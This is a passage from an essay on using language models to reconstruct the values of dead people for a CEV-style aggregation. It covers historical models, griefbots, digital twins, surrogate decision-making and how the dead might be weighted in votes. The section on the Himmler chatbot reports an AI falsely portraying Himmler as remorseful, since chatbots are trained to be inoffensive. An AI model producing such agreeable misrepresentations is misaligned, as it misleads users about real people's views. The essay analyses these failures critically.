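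Likelihood scoring and free generation measure different abilities. A high likelihood score would mean that a model's probabilities reflect how common different statements were in a period's writing. An investigator would need such a model to estimate how opinion was divided, but Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model does this well enough yet. A high score in free generation shows that a model can produce at least one plausible answer, perhaps after a long chain of reasoning, but not how common that answer was.

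The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 mismatched descriptions, so that it answered as the wrong sort of writer. Its writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, which shows that the model adjusts to the speaker. It still kept four-fifths of its score. This is partly to be expected, because some questions describe the speaker in their own text, but a passage can evidently score fairly well by sounding right for the period, even if it doesn't suit the speaker.

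Modern models also tend to caricature the past. Underwood and colleagues found that models had nineteenth-century characters say "thee" and "thou" where they would not have, and made women exaggeratedly pious. The pronouns are a matter of style, but the piety would mislead anyone trying to reconstruct values. Simulating more women would not correct the average if the model makes all of them too devout.

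These faults may not last. The best writing score rose from 26.0 for GPT-4o to 71.7 for GPT-5.6 in two years. When the researchers had reasoning models choose between their own poor answers and authentic ones, the models picked the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time. Since they can recognise pastiche, they can probably learn to write less of it.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model matches published writers. Underwood and colleagues caution that published writing disproportionately reflects elite experience, and that checking whether a model represents people drawn at random from the streets of 1850 would require a different test, which would be very difficult to build.

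### Archives, minds and populations

Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, argues that these models represent the structure of surviving archives and do not simulate past minds or populations. Literacy, genre and preservation have shaped those archives. Poibeau distinguishes textual, discursive and population-level claims, and asks which of them a model can support.

- **A textual claim** is about wording. A medical textbook of 1888 gives "the real cause" of blood flow, where a modern model writes "the primary driver", a phrase that Underwood and colleagues note was rare before 1960.
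- **A discursive claim** is about how people wrote and argued about a subject, such as whether official reports on Indian education usually credited Macaulay.
- **A population-level claim** is about what people thought, including those who never wrote about the subject. What Indian parents in 1882 wanted from schools is an example.

The way developers train a model supports Poibeau's argument, because training makes the surviving text more probable and so gives authors weight roughly in proportion to their share of the words in the collection. If a clergyman's sermons run to two million words and a laundress's only surviving letter has 500 words, the sermons carry 4,000 times as much weight. In TypewriterLM's collection, the records of London's main criminal court, which include the speech of many ordinary witnesses, make up 0.07% of the text. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026)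 trained a model on texts from 1800 to 1875 that contain about five male pronouns for every female one. When Breen asked 70 copies of Talkie about their age, home and profession, the answers described mostly men, often in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman.

A more powerful model would not solve this. In the example of the tenants and the common land, 75% of the surviving papers favoured enclosure, although only half of the tenants did. A model that learned those papers perfectly would also put support at 75%.

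Historians also have only surviving archives, yet they sometimes reach sound conclusions about whole populations by allowing for who wrote the sources and comparing them with other evidence. An investigator could treat a model's answers the same way. Michael Varnum suggested to Scientific American that researchers weight a model's responses to account for the bias and check them against other historical records, though he expected this to be difficult.

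An investigator could have a model answer as people of each class and weight the answers by class size, as with the writers and peasants in the invented district. Breen suggests basing a thousand simulated French people of the late eighteenth century on inventories, parish records and court testimony. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth (2025), in *History LLMs*, report that models with strict cutoffs reproduce the beliefs, uncertainties and moral judgements of a period more reliably. They built one such family of models, Ranke-4B. Even elite texts contain some evidence about other people, because writers share many assumptions with neighbours who never write and may reveal these without meaning to.

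Language models trained on old texts can support claims about whole populations, but each claim needs evidence from outside the model. Weighting simulated labourers correctly does not help if their answers come mainly from what gentlemen wrote about labourers. The French grievance lists of 1789 would make a good test. Researchers could train a model only on French texts from before that year and ask it what villagers would complain about. If censorship ranked near the top of its answers, as it did in the nobles' lists, the model would be attributing the concerns of educated people to everyone. If it ranked near the bottom, as it did in the parish lists, there would be some reason to trust the model about other French villagers of the time, though no such test is possible for the farmers of 3000 BCE.

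Historical models can be useful in research without supporting claims about whole populations. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk with either Talkie or a modern model. Those who talked with Talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral. The experiment measured the opinions of living people, and Yakura and colleagues state that talking with such a model does not establish what a past population believed.

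### The level a claim about idealised preferences needs

To say what the people of a period would want on reflection, an investigator has to know their starting values, which requires at least a population-level claim. The investigator also needs an account of how those values would change, and none of Poibeau's levels includes one.

Luo and colleagues suggest studying how models like TypewriterLM react to later events. An investigator could, for example, describe the First World War to the model and ask for its opinion of empires. The answer would imitate the training text, which contains many first reactions to new things but nothing written by anyone who had decades to think about the war, so it would not be the considered view of someone from 1913. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian's model was given the word "computer", it described a "hypertrophied lung". That may reveal something about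 associations in Victorian writing, but a Victorian who had learned what a computer does would not describe it that way.

Textual and discursive claims are still useful in a reconstruction. To follow the rule that starting values should be described in terms the person could have accepted, investigators need to know which terms and arguments were in circulation. A model trained on the right texts could supply some of that knowledge. Breen recommends using historical models this way, to explore what historians call the "mental furniture" of a period. The same knowledge would help an investigator who chose to ask what a dead person would want given only the best information of that person's day.

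### Why a period's model is not evidence about one person

Suppose somebody trained an excellent language model on everything that survives from sixteenth-century Friuli except the trial records of the miller Menocchio, then prompted it for a local miller's view of the origin of the world. The model would probably generate the view that God created the world from nothing, which is a good guess for most millers but wrong for Menocchio.

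The model would give the same answer whatever Menocchio had believed, because it had no information about him. Its answer is only a prior, as with the farmer of 3000 BCE, and an investigator who has already used it as one cannot count it again as evidence about Menocchio.

Adding one person's papers to the training text would change little. A million tokens of letters would be one part in 260,000 of Talkie's collection, so the model would still mostly produce what was common in the rest. Telling a historical model to answer as a famous individual doesn't help either. Breen calls chatting with a simulated Abraham Lincoln a ruse, because a language model has no special access to the private thoughts of people whose published words it learned from.

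A model of a period could still help an investigator read what one person left. It could estimate how probable each phrase in a trial record was, given the question before it and the habits of the court. A high probability would suggest a formula, like the "good men" in the sentence on Laurence, while improbable phrases would be less likely to have come from the inquisitor or the notary, although scanning errors also produce improbable text. Menocchio's remark about cheese would presumably score as very improbable, which is why an investigator can learn a good deal about him from it. But the evidence would be his own words in the court's record, so the method would not work for the many millers who left none.

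## What chatbots of particular people show about fidelity

A language model of a whole period cannot distinguish Menocchio from his neighbours, but a chatbot given information about one person might. Companies now sell griefbots, chatbots that imitate a particular dead person for those who knew them, and researchers build similar bots of living people. A reconstruction needs fidelity, meaning that the bot's answers match what the person would have said. People can find a bot convincing, and even love talking to it, when its fidelity is low or unknown.

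### Talking with a dead relative

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Colorado Boulder study in which 16 bereaved people each chatted by text with two bots of the same dead relative or friend. One bot spoke as the dead person, and the other spoke about them, like a family archivist. Each conversation lasted about 20 minutes, and the order of the bots varied. A researcher behind the scenes passed the messages to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and lightly edited its replies. The model's only information about the dead person was what the participant had written in a short survey and said at the start of the session.

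HealthDay (2026) reported that participants strongly preferred the first-person bot and that all of them would try it again. Manning and colleagues report more cautiously that participants generally found the first-person bot more immediate, but that the difference mattered less than the researchers had expected, partly because several people talked to the archivist as if it were their grandmother or grandfather anyway. One woman thought the archivist was the better likeness because it talked at people rather than with them, as her grandmother had.

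Familiar phrasing mattered more to participants than correct facts. One man's bot got his stepfather's background right but greeted him as "champ", which his stepfather would never have done, and he could not get back into the conversation. Another participant noticed her bot using Spanish endearments that her grandmother didn't use, and decided to overlook them.

These are sensible things to want from a griefbot, but they are poor evidence that it has the person's values right. A bot could stop saying "champ" and still be wrong about what the stepfather believed. Participants also asked questions whose answers they did not know, so they could not check the replies. One participant was struck when the bot asked, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where the line had come from, but many kindly older relatives could have said it.

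The model built each bot from the participant's own description, so when the participant recognised the result, this mostly showed that the model had followed the description. Jed Brubaker, one of the researchers, says in CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* that even a single prompt can produce a "reasonable, although thin" likeness. Jack Manning, who lost his sister when he was 11, says in Science News' *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* that he would not want to talk to a bot of her because it might show him that he remembers her wrongly, but a bot built only from his memories could not do that.

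Sometimes a bot comforts people because it is inaccurate. In *Should AI be allowed to resurrect the dead?*, Muldoon describes a Chinese content creator, whom he calls Roro, whose mother had often followed care with criticism. After her mother died, Roro wrote out the main events of her mother's life for a company that makes AI characters, and adjusted the bot's replies until she was satisfied. She changed parts of the story as she did this, and the bot became gentler and more attentive than her mother had been. Roro found this healing, though a faithful bot would presumably have criticised her. The bot is therefore better evidence of what Roro had wanted from her mother than of what her mother wanted.

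To test whether recognition depends on values, researchers could build two bots with the same vocabulary and life story, one forgiving and the other unforgiving, and see whether relatives could pick the one that matches the dead person. If they could not, their recognition of either bot would not be evidence of whether the dead person forgave people.

### Christopher Pelkey's statement to the court

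In Arizona, an unchecked likeness of this kind affected a prison sentence. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey at a red light in 2021. According to ABC News' *AI-generated video gave victim a voice at his killer's sentencing in Arizona*, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, was struggling to write her own statement for the 2025 sentencing and decided to write one for her brother instead. Her husband and a friend then used AI to make a video of Pelkey delivering it. The likeness told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and that he believed in forgiveness.

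The judge, Todd Lang, said that from what he had learned about Pelkey, he imagined Pelkey would have felt that way. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, at least a year more than prosecutors had asked for. Good Morning America quotes Wales telling a local television station that friends and family agreed the video was "a true representation" of how her brother would have thought.

Wales did not simply attribute her own wishes to her brother, which is some reason to trust the script. The family was angry and had asked for the maximum sentence. But she told KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) that the family's job that day was to humanise him, and portraying him as forgiving helps do that. The friends and relatives who confirmed the script also knew Pelkey only as he was before the shooting. He may well have been a forgiving man, but nobody had seen him decide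 whether to forgive someone who killed him. Even if he would have forgiven his killer, we would not know how long a sentence he would have wanted.

On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing (Bontke 2026, *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*). The three judges wrote that the video showed Pelkey's thoughts as "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister" (CBS News, *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*). According to KJZZ, they also thought the video erased the line between what his family thought he would have said and what he might actually have said. Prosecutors are appealing to the state's Supreme Court.

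The judges' distinction applies to any reconstruction of the dead. The video added no information about Pelkey's views, but it made Wales's inference look like his testimony. If she had simply said that she thought her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, Lang could have weighed the same evidence as her opinion.

### An apologetic Himmler

When the dead person is famous, the historical record can contradict the bot. In early 2023, an app called Historical Figures used a language model to imitate thousands of dead people. Its imitation of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, expressed regret for the Holocaust. The real Himmler told SS officers at Posen in October 1943 that the extermination of the Jews was a glorious page in their history, and there is no good evidence that he came to regret it before he killed himself in 1945.

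The most likely explanation is that developers train chatbots to be inoffensive, and an apology is the least offensive thing a chatbot playing Himmler can produce. The app presented the apology as Himmler's own, which misrepresented his starting values. He might have repented if he had known more and thought longer, but the app did not derive the apology from his motives, so there was no support for treating it as an account of his idealised preferences.

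Most people notice the error when a chatbot of Himmler expresses remorse. The same kind of error is much harder to spot in a bot of someone obscure, especially if the bot portrays that person as agreeing with the user. A bot of Menocchio that spoke warmly of religious freedom, for example, might please everyone who used it.

### What relatives and experts get right

Researchers can compare a prediction about a living person with that person's real answer. Doctors have long needed such comparisons because they often ask relatives what an unconscious patient would want. To test relatives' predictions, researchers describe an imaginary illness to someone who can still answer, ask which treatments they would accept, and separately ask a relative to predict the answers.

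*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who would decide for them). The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy. Later evidence is similar but slightly more mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median agreement of 71%, and one of the studies it lists found that surrogates were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's wishes.

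A figure like 68% means little until we know how well a stranger would have done. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* shows why. In one scenario, 200 patients chose between no treatment and tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Relatives predicted their choices with 96% accuracy. But 195 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who guessed "yes" every time would have been right 97.5% of the time.

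A measure called kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of pairs who agreed and pₑ is the share who would have agreed if the relatives' predictions had nothing to do with the particular patient. The relatives also said "yes" 195 times, so pₑ is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.9513, and

κ = (0.96 − 0.9513) / (1 − 0.9513) ≈ 0.18

Relatives were right 76.5% of the time overall, but kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the study's four scenarios. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

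Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tried out a stranger of this kind. They wrote a crude rule from surveys of what Americans in general want. It predicted that patients would accept life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases. Relatives, on the same scenarios, were right in 78.4%. (Both did better than 68% probably because these scenarios were easier than most.)

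Relatives who had lived with the patient for years were no more accurate overall than a rule that used no knowledge of that patient. They may still know something the rule misses. If they are right about different patients from the ones the rule gets right, combining the two would be more accurate than using either alone. Relatives are also the people who would be asked to vouch for a griefbot, or for a script like the one Wales wrote.

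*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) tested whether experts on Daniel Dennett's writings could tell his answers from a machine's. The researchers gave GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, further training on Dennett's works, then put ten philosophical questions to both the model and Dennett. For each question, the experts tried to pick out Dennett's answer from a set that also held four by the model. They succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing and the 80% the researchers had predicted. On two of the questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's.

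The model could evidently write plausible imitations of Dennett in 2023, and today's models are far better writers. But the experiment measured whether experts could pick out Dennett's real answer, not whether the model's answers matched his views. When two of the model's four answers to a question contradicted each other, at least one was not his view, however much it sounded like him. Testing fidelity would have meant asking readers to mark which answers Dennett would accept, or asking Dennett himself, which has been impossible since he died in 2024.

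### Digital twins of living people

A digital twin is a language model given data about one living person and asked to answer as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test so far. Its 1,784 participants had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, politics, finances and reasoning. The researchers gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1, then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods.

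They scored each answer by dividing the gap between twin and person by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also measured correlation across people, which is high when people who give higher answers than others have twins that do too.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
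|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age, sex, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of about 0.75 is only slightly higher than the 0.73 reached by a model given no information about the person, and random answers reach 0.63. The difference in accuracy between models given 500 of the person's answers and models given 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant.

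The extra answers did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people of similar background rate how little control they feel they have, one at 2 out of 7 and the other at 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from all the data might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but the second pair puts the two people in the right order. The correlation is still weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence.

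The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person (a distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the person's own (0.252). The twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people outside the political middle. They also seemed to give socially approved answers too often, and they correctly answered factual questions that the people got wrong.

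Each of these faults would be worse for the dead. Records of the poor and the unconventional are already the scarcest. A twin of Menocchio that was too sensible might predict that he would stop talking about religion after the Inquisition released him, but he kept talking about it.

Peng and colleagues also tried other settings and other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best correlation they got was 0.232. Stronger models have come out since and may do better, but these results suggest that a better model is not enough.

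*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) shows how a low average error can hide a failure to capture individuals. The researchers gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people, averaging about 870 words per person, and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. The questionnaire scores five traits from 1 to 5, including openness to new ideas and experiences.

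After reading a person's posts, GPT-4 estimated their openness with an average error of 0.50 points. Drawing a score at random from the general population gave an error of 0.68, but two smaller models that saw no posts were off by only 0.47, so GPT-4's advantage over the random draw may not have come from the posts. Most of these Facebook users scored high on openness, so a model that tended to give everyone a high score would look accurate. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half, and 1.1 for the least open quarter.

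Di Cursi and colleagues used old models and little text, so the size of the errors may be a poor guide to how current systems perform. Splitting the group still matters when reconstructing an unusual person such as Menocchio.

### Why long interviews did better

Other twins have done much better. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes a study by J. S. Park and colleagues, who had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. People don't answer a survey the same way twice, so Park and colleagues divided each twin's accuracy by how well the person matched their own answers two weeks later. If a person repeats 80% of their answers and the twin gets 66% of all the answers right, the score is about 0.83.

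That was the average score on the General Social Survey for twins built from interviews, compared with 0.74 for twins built only from demographics. In economic games, which measure what people do with money rather than what they say, the score was 0.66.

The gain over demographics is much larger than in the study with 500 survey answers. One possible reason is that an interview lets people explain why they hold a view, which helps predict their other views. Another is that the interviews covered some of the same topics as the test. Peng and colleagues object that the transcripts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the two overlapped.

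Kinzinger and Hartmann got good results without interviews. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59, three times that of the American twins. Both measures rose as the model received more of a person's answers, though most of the benefit came from the most informative three-quarters. But the American twins were tested on new studies about new subjects, while the held-back German questions came from the same survey as the answers the model received, so some were probably close to questions it already had answers to.

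The relevance of the information seems to matter more than the amount. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that a small set of answers closely related to personality predicted people's personality scores nearly as well as everything known about them. For the dead, this suggests that forty years of a farmer's accounts may be less useful than one letter about a quarrel with the priest. The format matters too. In the German study, the models were more accurate when given a person's original answers than when given a written summary of the person. An investigator should therefore probably give a model Szilard's letters rather than his biography.

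Zhang and Ma also tested whether twins respond to the date, using surveys from different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling one model the date and what was happening barely changed its accuracy, which stayed between 0.765 and 0.770. A model that doesn't respond to the date might give the same answers for Szilard in 1939 and in 1945, though he wanted different things from the government in those years.

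### Predicting writings that the model has not seen

The dead cannot answer new questions, but many of them wrote later in life about questions they had not addressed before. An investigator can hide those later writings and try to predict them.

One team could give a model everything Szilard wrote up to the end of 1944. A second team would read his papers from 1945 onwards and turn them into questions with definite answers, such as whether he favoured showing the bomb to the Japanese before using it, or whether he wanted soldiers or civilians to control atomic research after the war. The model would give a probability for each answer before anyone revealed the right one. This test would concentrate on one writer, unlike the Chronologic benchmark.

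Szilard is a poor choice for a first trial, because any modern model's training data includes accounts of his petition. Lesser-known people whose letters nobody has published or scanned would be much better. Researchers would also need to check their earlier letters for notes that an archivist or a grandchild added later.

The results would mean little without something to compare them with. The relatives and the digital twins looked good until researchers compared them with a stranger's guesses, so the most important comparison is with a predictor that knows only the person's period, place, sex and class. Two more would be useful:

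- **No change.** This predictor repeats the person's last recorded view on the subject, or on the nearest subject. Since adults seldom change their minds for good, it will be hard to beat.
- **Someone else's papers.** The same model receives the letters of a similar person and makes the same predictions. If it does just as well, it was not using what was particular to the person.

The score should depend on confidence as well as accuracy, because CEV's safeguard for uncertain volitions works only if the AI knows when it is likely to be wrong. A standard way to combine the two is the Brier score,

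B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the model gave to its chosen answer to question i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Dividing by the score of the period-and-class predictor gives a measure of skill,

skill = 1 − B / B(period and class)

which is 0 for a model that adds nothing and 1 for a perfect one. Here are some invented results on 100 questions.

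| Predictor | Right answers | Confidence in each | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period and class only | 70 | 70% | 0.210 | 0 |
| Reconstruction A | 80 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.24 |
| Reconstruction B | 80 | 99% | 0.196 | 0.07 |
| Reconstruction C | 75 | 99% | 0.245 | −0.17 |

A and B give the right answer equally often, but B loses most of its advantage because it is almost certain every time. C is right more often than the stranger but does worse because it is nearly sure of 25 wrong answers. An AI that relied on C would do better to ignore the person's papers and use the averages for their class.

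It would also help to look separately at the questions on which the person disagreed with most people like them. Suppose the period-and-class predictor always picks the usual view, so it gets 70 questions right and misses the 30 on which the person was unusual. A's 80 right answers might then consist of 68 of the 70 and only 12 of the 30. A would still be more accurate than the predictor overall, but it would misrepresent the person on most of the subjects where they differed from their class, and those subjects are the main reason for reconstructing an individual.

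No reconstruction could be right every time, because people contradict themselves. The dead cannot retake the survey after two weeks, but comparing pairs of letters from the same month, in which the person discussed the same subject with two different correspondents, can give a rough estimate of their consistency. If the paired letters agree only 85% of the time, a model that predicts 80% of the hidden answers is doing about as well as anyone could hope.

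The test would be most useful if investigators repeated it with less and less evidence. They could start with someone's whole archive, then remove letters at random until only ten remain, then one, and finally only an entry in a tax list. At some point the model's skill would fall to zero. This would show roughly how much has to survive before we can learn more from a dead person's record than from their class, and therefore which dead people anyone could represent as individuals. Removing the letters that a family would have burned would be more realistic than removing letters at random.

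Menocchio's two trials allow a small version of the same test. An investigator could give a model only the records up to his release in 1586 and have it predict what he would be saying about God, the Church and other religions by 1599. The result would be weak evidence, because he is one man, he was frightened on both occasions, and any model trained on text about Ginzburg's book would already have the answer in its training data. Less famous people who also came before the Inquisition twice would make better subjects.

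### What a successful prediction would leave unproved

If a model could not use Szilard's papers up to 1944 to predict what he wrote in 1946, that would be strong evidence against it. There would be little reason to trust its account of what he would want after fifty years of reflection.

A successful prediction would show less. As source criticism would suggest, a model might predict the wording of Szilard's petition perfectly only because it had learned how he addressed presidents. Questions drawn from his private letters would reduce this problem but not remove it. Everyone in the test would also have left plenty of writing from two stages of life, so success would not show that the method works for people who left a single page.

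The largest gap is between the changes the test can observe and those idealisation requires. Between 1944 and 1964, Szilard grew older, learned what happened at Hiroshima, argued with colleagues and read the newspapers. These experiences are far from the conditions CEV assumes. Nobody has met those conditions, so there are no observed idealised preferences to compare a prediction with.

Investigators could improve the test a little by setting the cutoff date just after a person learned a fact that mattered to them, such as the defeat of Germany for Szilard. The test would then measure how well the model predicts that person's response to new knowledge, rather than to the passing of time. A model that predicted many people's responses to many such facts would deserve more trust than one that predicted only what they went on believing.

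But two models could do equally well on every such test and make different predictions about the idealised Szilard. If he learned that the Cold War had ended without a nuclear war, one model might predict that he would come to accept that the weapons had helped to keep the peace, and the other that he would call it luck and want them abolished. He died in 1964, so neither his open papers nor the hidden ones could show which prediction was right.

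## Using an uncertain reconstruction in a bargain

Suppose the designers of a CEV machine decide to include the dead anyway. They have a fairly good reconstruction of Szilard, a patchy one of Menocchio, and only a prior for the farmer of 3000 BCE. All three would enter the same negotiation as the living, and someone has to decide how much say each gets.

### Counting the votes

The simplest rule gives one vote to everyone who has ever lived. On the Population Reference Bureau's figures, about 109 billion people have died and 8 billion are alive, so the dead would hold

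109 / (109 + 8) ≈ 93%

of the votes. Now suppose that 1% of the dead, or 1.09 billion people, left enough for someone to reconstruct them as individuals. The designers' prior has to supply the votes of the other 107.9 billion, which are

(0.99 × 109) / 117 ≈ 92%

of the total. The 1% is a guess, but the result does not depend much on it, or on the disputed number of births.

| Assumption | Living | Reconstructed dead | Dead known only from the prior |
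|---|---|---|---|
| 117 billion births, 1% of the dead reconstructed | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| 117 billion births, all 9.7 billion possible writers reconstructed | 7% | 8% | 85% |
| 66 billion births, 1% of the dead reconstructed | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| 66 billion births, leaving out those who died in childhood, 1% of the rest reconstructed | 21% | 1% | 78% |

If P is the support that the prior assigns to the unrecorded dead, and X is the support among everyone else, then on the first row's assumptions

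total support = 0.922P + 0.078X

A proposal wins a majority whenever the prior P is above 54.2% and loses whenever P is below 45.8%, however the living and the reconstructed dead vote. A designer who changes P from 45% to 55% therefore decides the outcome alone. Each percentage point of P is worth 1.08 billion votes, about as many as all the reconstructed dead have.

CEV's safeguard for uncertain volitions should give these guessed votes little weight, but if 92% of the base is guesses, the AI may have little left to act on. Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or to shut down, if it finds humanity's volition too unpredictable. Including the dead on equal terms might trigger this response on almost every question, which would be safe but would give neither the living nor the dead what they wanted.

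Bargaining can be even more sensitive to the prior than voting, because what a party can demand depends on what happens if the talks fail. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a danger in Bostrom's original parliament, where the fallback gives each member an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1% of members would create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a paradise would be good. Even if every other dictator would create a paradise, the fallback is worth

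0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to the other members. This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would concede everything to avoid it.

If the dead were included, the prior alone could produce that 1%. This would happen if it implied that about 1.1% of the unrecorded dead would still want their enemies or heretics to suffer forever after full reflection. People who may never have existed would then control the outcome. Yudkowsky considers the danger more than enough reason to reject this fallback.

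### Errors shared by billions of people

Estimates of what the dead would want probably share errors, so averaging over more people does not remove them. No one can measure these errors, but researchers have measured similar ones for living voters. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave two language models short profiles of 5,141 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020, and had the models predict each vote. Both models were right about 85% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated Biden's share of these votes to within 3.1 points, and a smaller model, Llama, came within 1.4.

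These figures don't show the large errors about groups. Claude underestimated men's support for Biden by 10.6 points and overestimated women's by 3.5, making the gap between them over three times its real size. Both models overestimated Native American voters' support for Biden by almost 14 points, though the survey included only 89 of these voters. Asking five times about each voter and taking the majority answer did not help, because Claude gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters.

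The total looked good partly because the errors for men and women were in opposite directions. That would be less likely with the dead. Most people who reached adulthood in the last few thousand years probably worked on the land, so a mistake about farmers would have little to offset it.

Qi and colleagues tested Claude by giving it only one fact about a voter. When that fact was the voter's sex, Claude chose the same candidate in all 20 attempts, assigning every man to one candidate and every woman to the other. The predicted gap between men and women was 18 times the real one. An AI that knew only the farmer's period, place and occupation would be in much the same position. Splitting each farmer's vote 0.8 to 0.2 works only if the model's estimate is 80%, and a model that behaved like Claude in this test would give 100%.

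Designers might hope to correct one model's mistakes by having many different models vote. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, worked out how far this can go. If each model is right with probability p, and ρ measures how strongly their errors go together, then the error of a majority vote among a very large number of models approaches

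Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the average into a probability. With independent errors, the limit would be zero. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing computer code, and found an average correlation of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. If each model is right 80% of the time, even an unlimited number of them would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one model. Repeated answers from a single model had a median correlation of 1, so repetition gained almost nothing.

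These tasks concerned the present and had known answers. Models asked about 3000 BCE would all rely on the same few excavation reports and the same theories about early farmers, so their errors would probably be more similar.

### Who controls the prior

A designer can change a prior without cheating. According to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), defensible choices in setting up simulated survey respondents can produce very different estimates. For example, when Qi and colleagues left sex out of the profiles, Claude's largest error about men or women fell by 42%. When they left out race, its average error about racial groups rose by 42%, and it underestimated Black voters' support for Biden by 18.5 points. Neither change much affected its accuracy on individuals.

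An instruction not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community doubled Claude's largest racial error, from 12.4 points to 25.8. Qi and colleagues could measure this because they had the real votes, but designers deciding whether to tell a model that the farmer owned land would have nothing to check the result against.

The designers might try to stay neutral by splitting the unrecorded votes evenly, so that they cancel out. On some questions this is absurd, since nobody thinks that half of all farmers wanted more of their children to die. The result also depends on how the designers divide up the options. If the options are to keep the common land open or to fence it, an even split gives fencing half the unrecorded votes. If the options are to keep it open, fence it for the lord, or fence it in equal shares for the tenants, the two kinds of fencing together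 get two thirds. With 92% of all votes coming from the prior, fencing of some kind would then have at least 61% support, whatever anyone else wanted.

People already accept a prior about what the dead wanted in the fixed rules that decide who inherits when someone dies without a will. Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, quotes the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who justified such rules as inferences about what the dead person probably wanted. Grotius found it incredible that a man would have wanted his property to go to whoever took it first. But a mistake in these rules misdirects one estate at a time, and anyone who dislikes them can make a will, whereas a mistaken prior in CEV could misdirect the whole future, and none of the dead it concerns could opt out.

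A government or company that set the prior could also claim the support of 108 billion people. Christopher Pelkey's video made his sister's opinion look like his own testimony, and such a claim would do the same on a far larger scale. As a precaution, several rival groups could publish their priors before anyone knows which proposals will come up. That would make it harder to choose a prior for its result, but the groups could still share the assumptions of their own time.

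### Five ways to weigh the dead

The moral case for **equal votes** is the simplest. The farmer's wishes mattered as much to him as Szilard's did to Szilard, and it was not the farmer's fault that he couldn't write. Bengtson (2020) offers some support from democratic theory, arguing in *Dead People and the All‐Affected Principle* that if everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say, the dead should too, because they can be harmed or legally affected. But a vote gives someone influence only if it would have been different had they wanted something different. Szilard's vote passes this test, and Menocchio's does on some subjects. The farmer's does not, so the designers hold the influence that equal votes appear to give him.

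**Weighting votes in proportion to evidence** would take that influence away from them. The designers could multiply each vote by a score like the skill measure for predicting hidden letters, which is 0 when someone's record adds nothing to what we know of their class. If the reconstructed dead had an average score of 0.2, they would together have about 3% of the total weight, and everyone else who has died would have none.

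This rule would reward literate people a second time, because those who could afford to write and store letters would also get more say in the future. Menocchio would get some weight because the Inquisition tried him, while a neighbour who kept the same doubts to himself would get none. Reweighting the people on record would not help groups with no one on record. The rule would also give the living a reason to write as much as possible.

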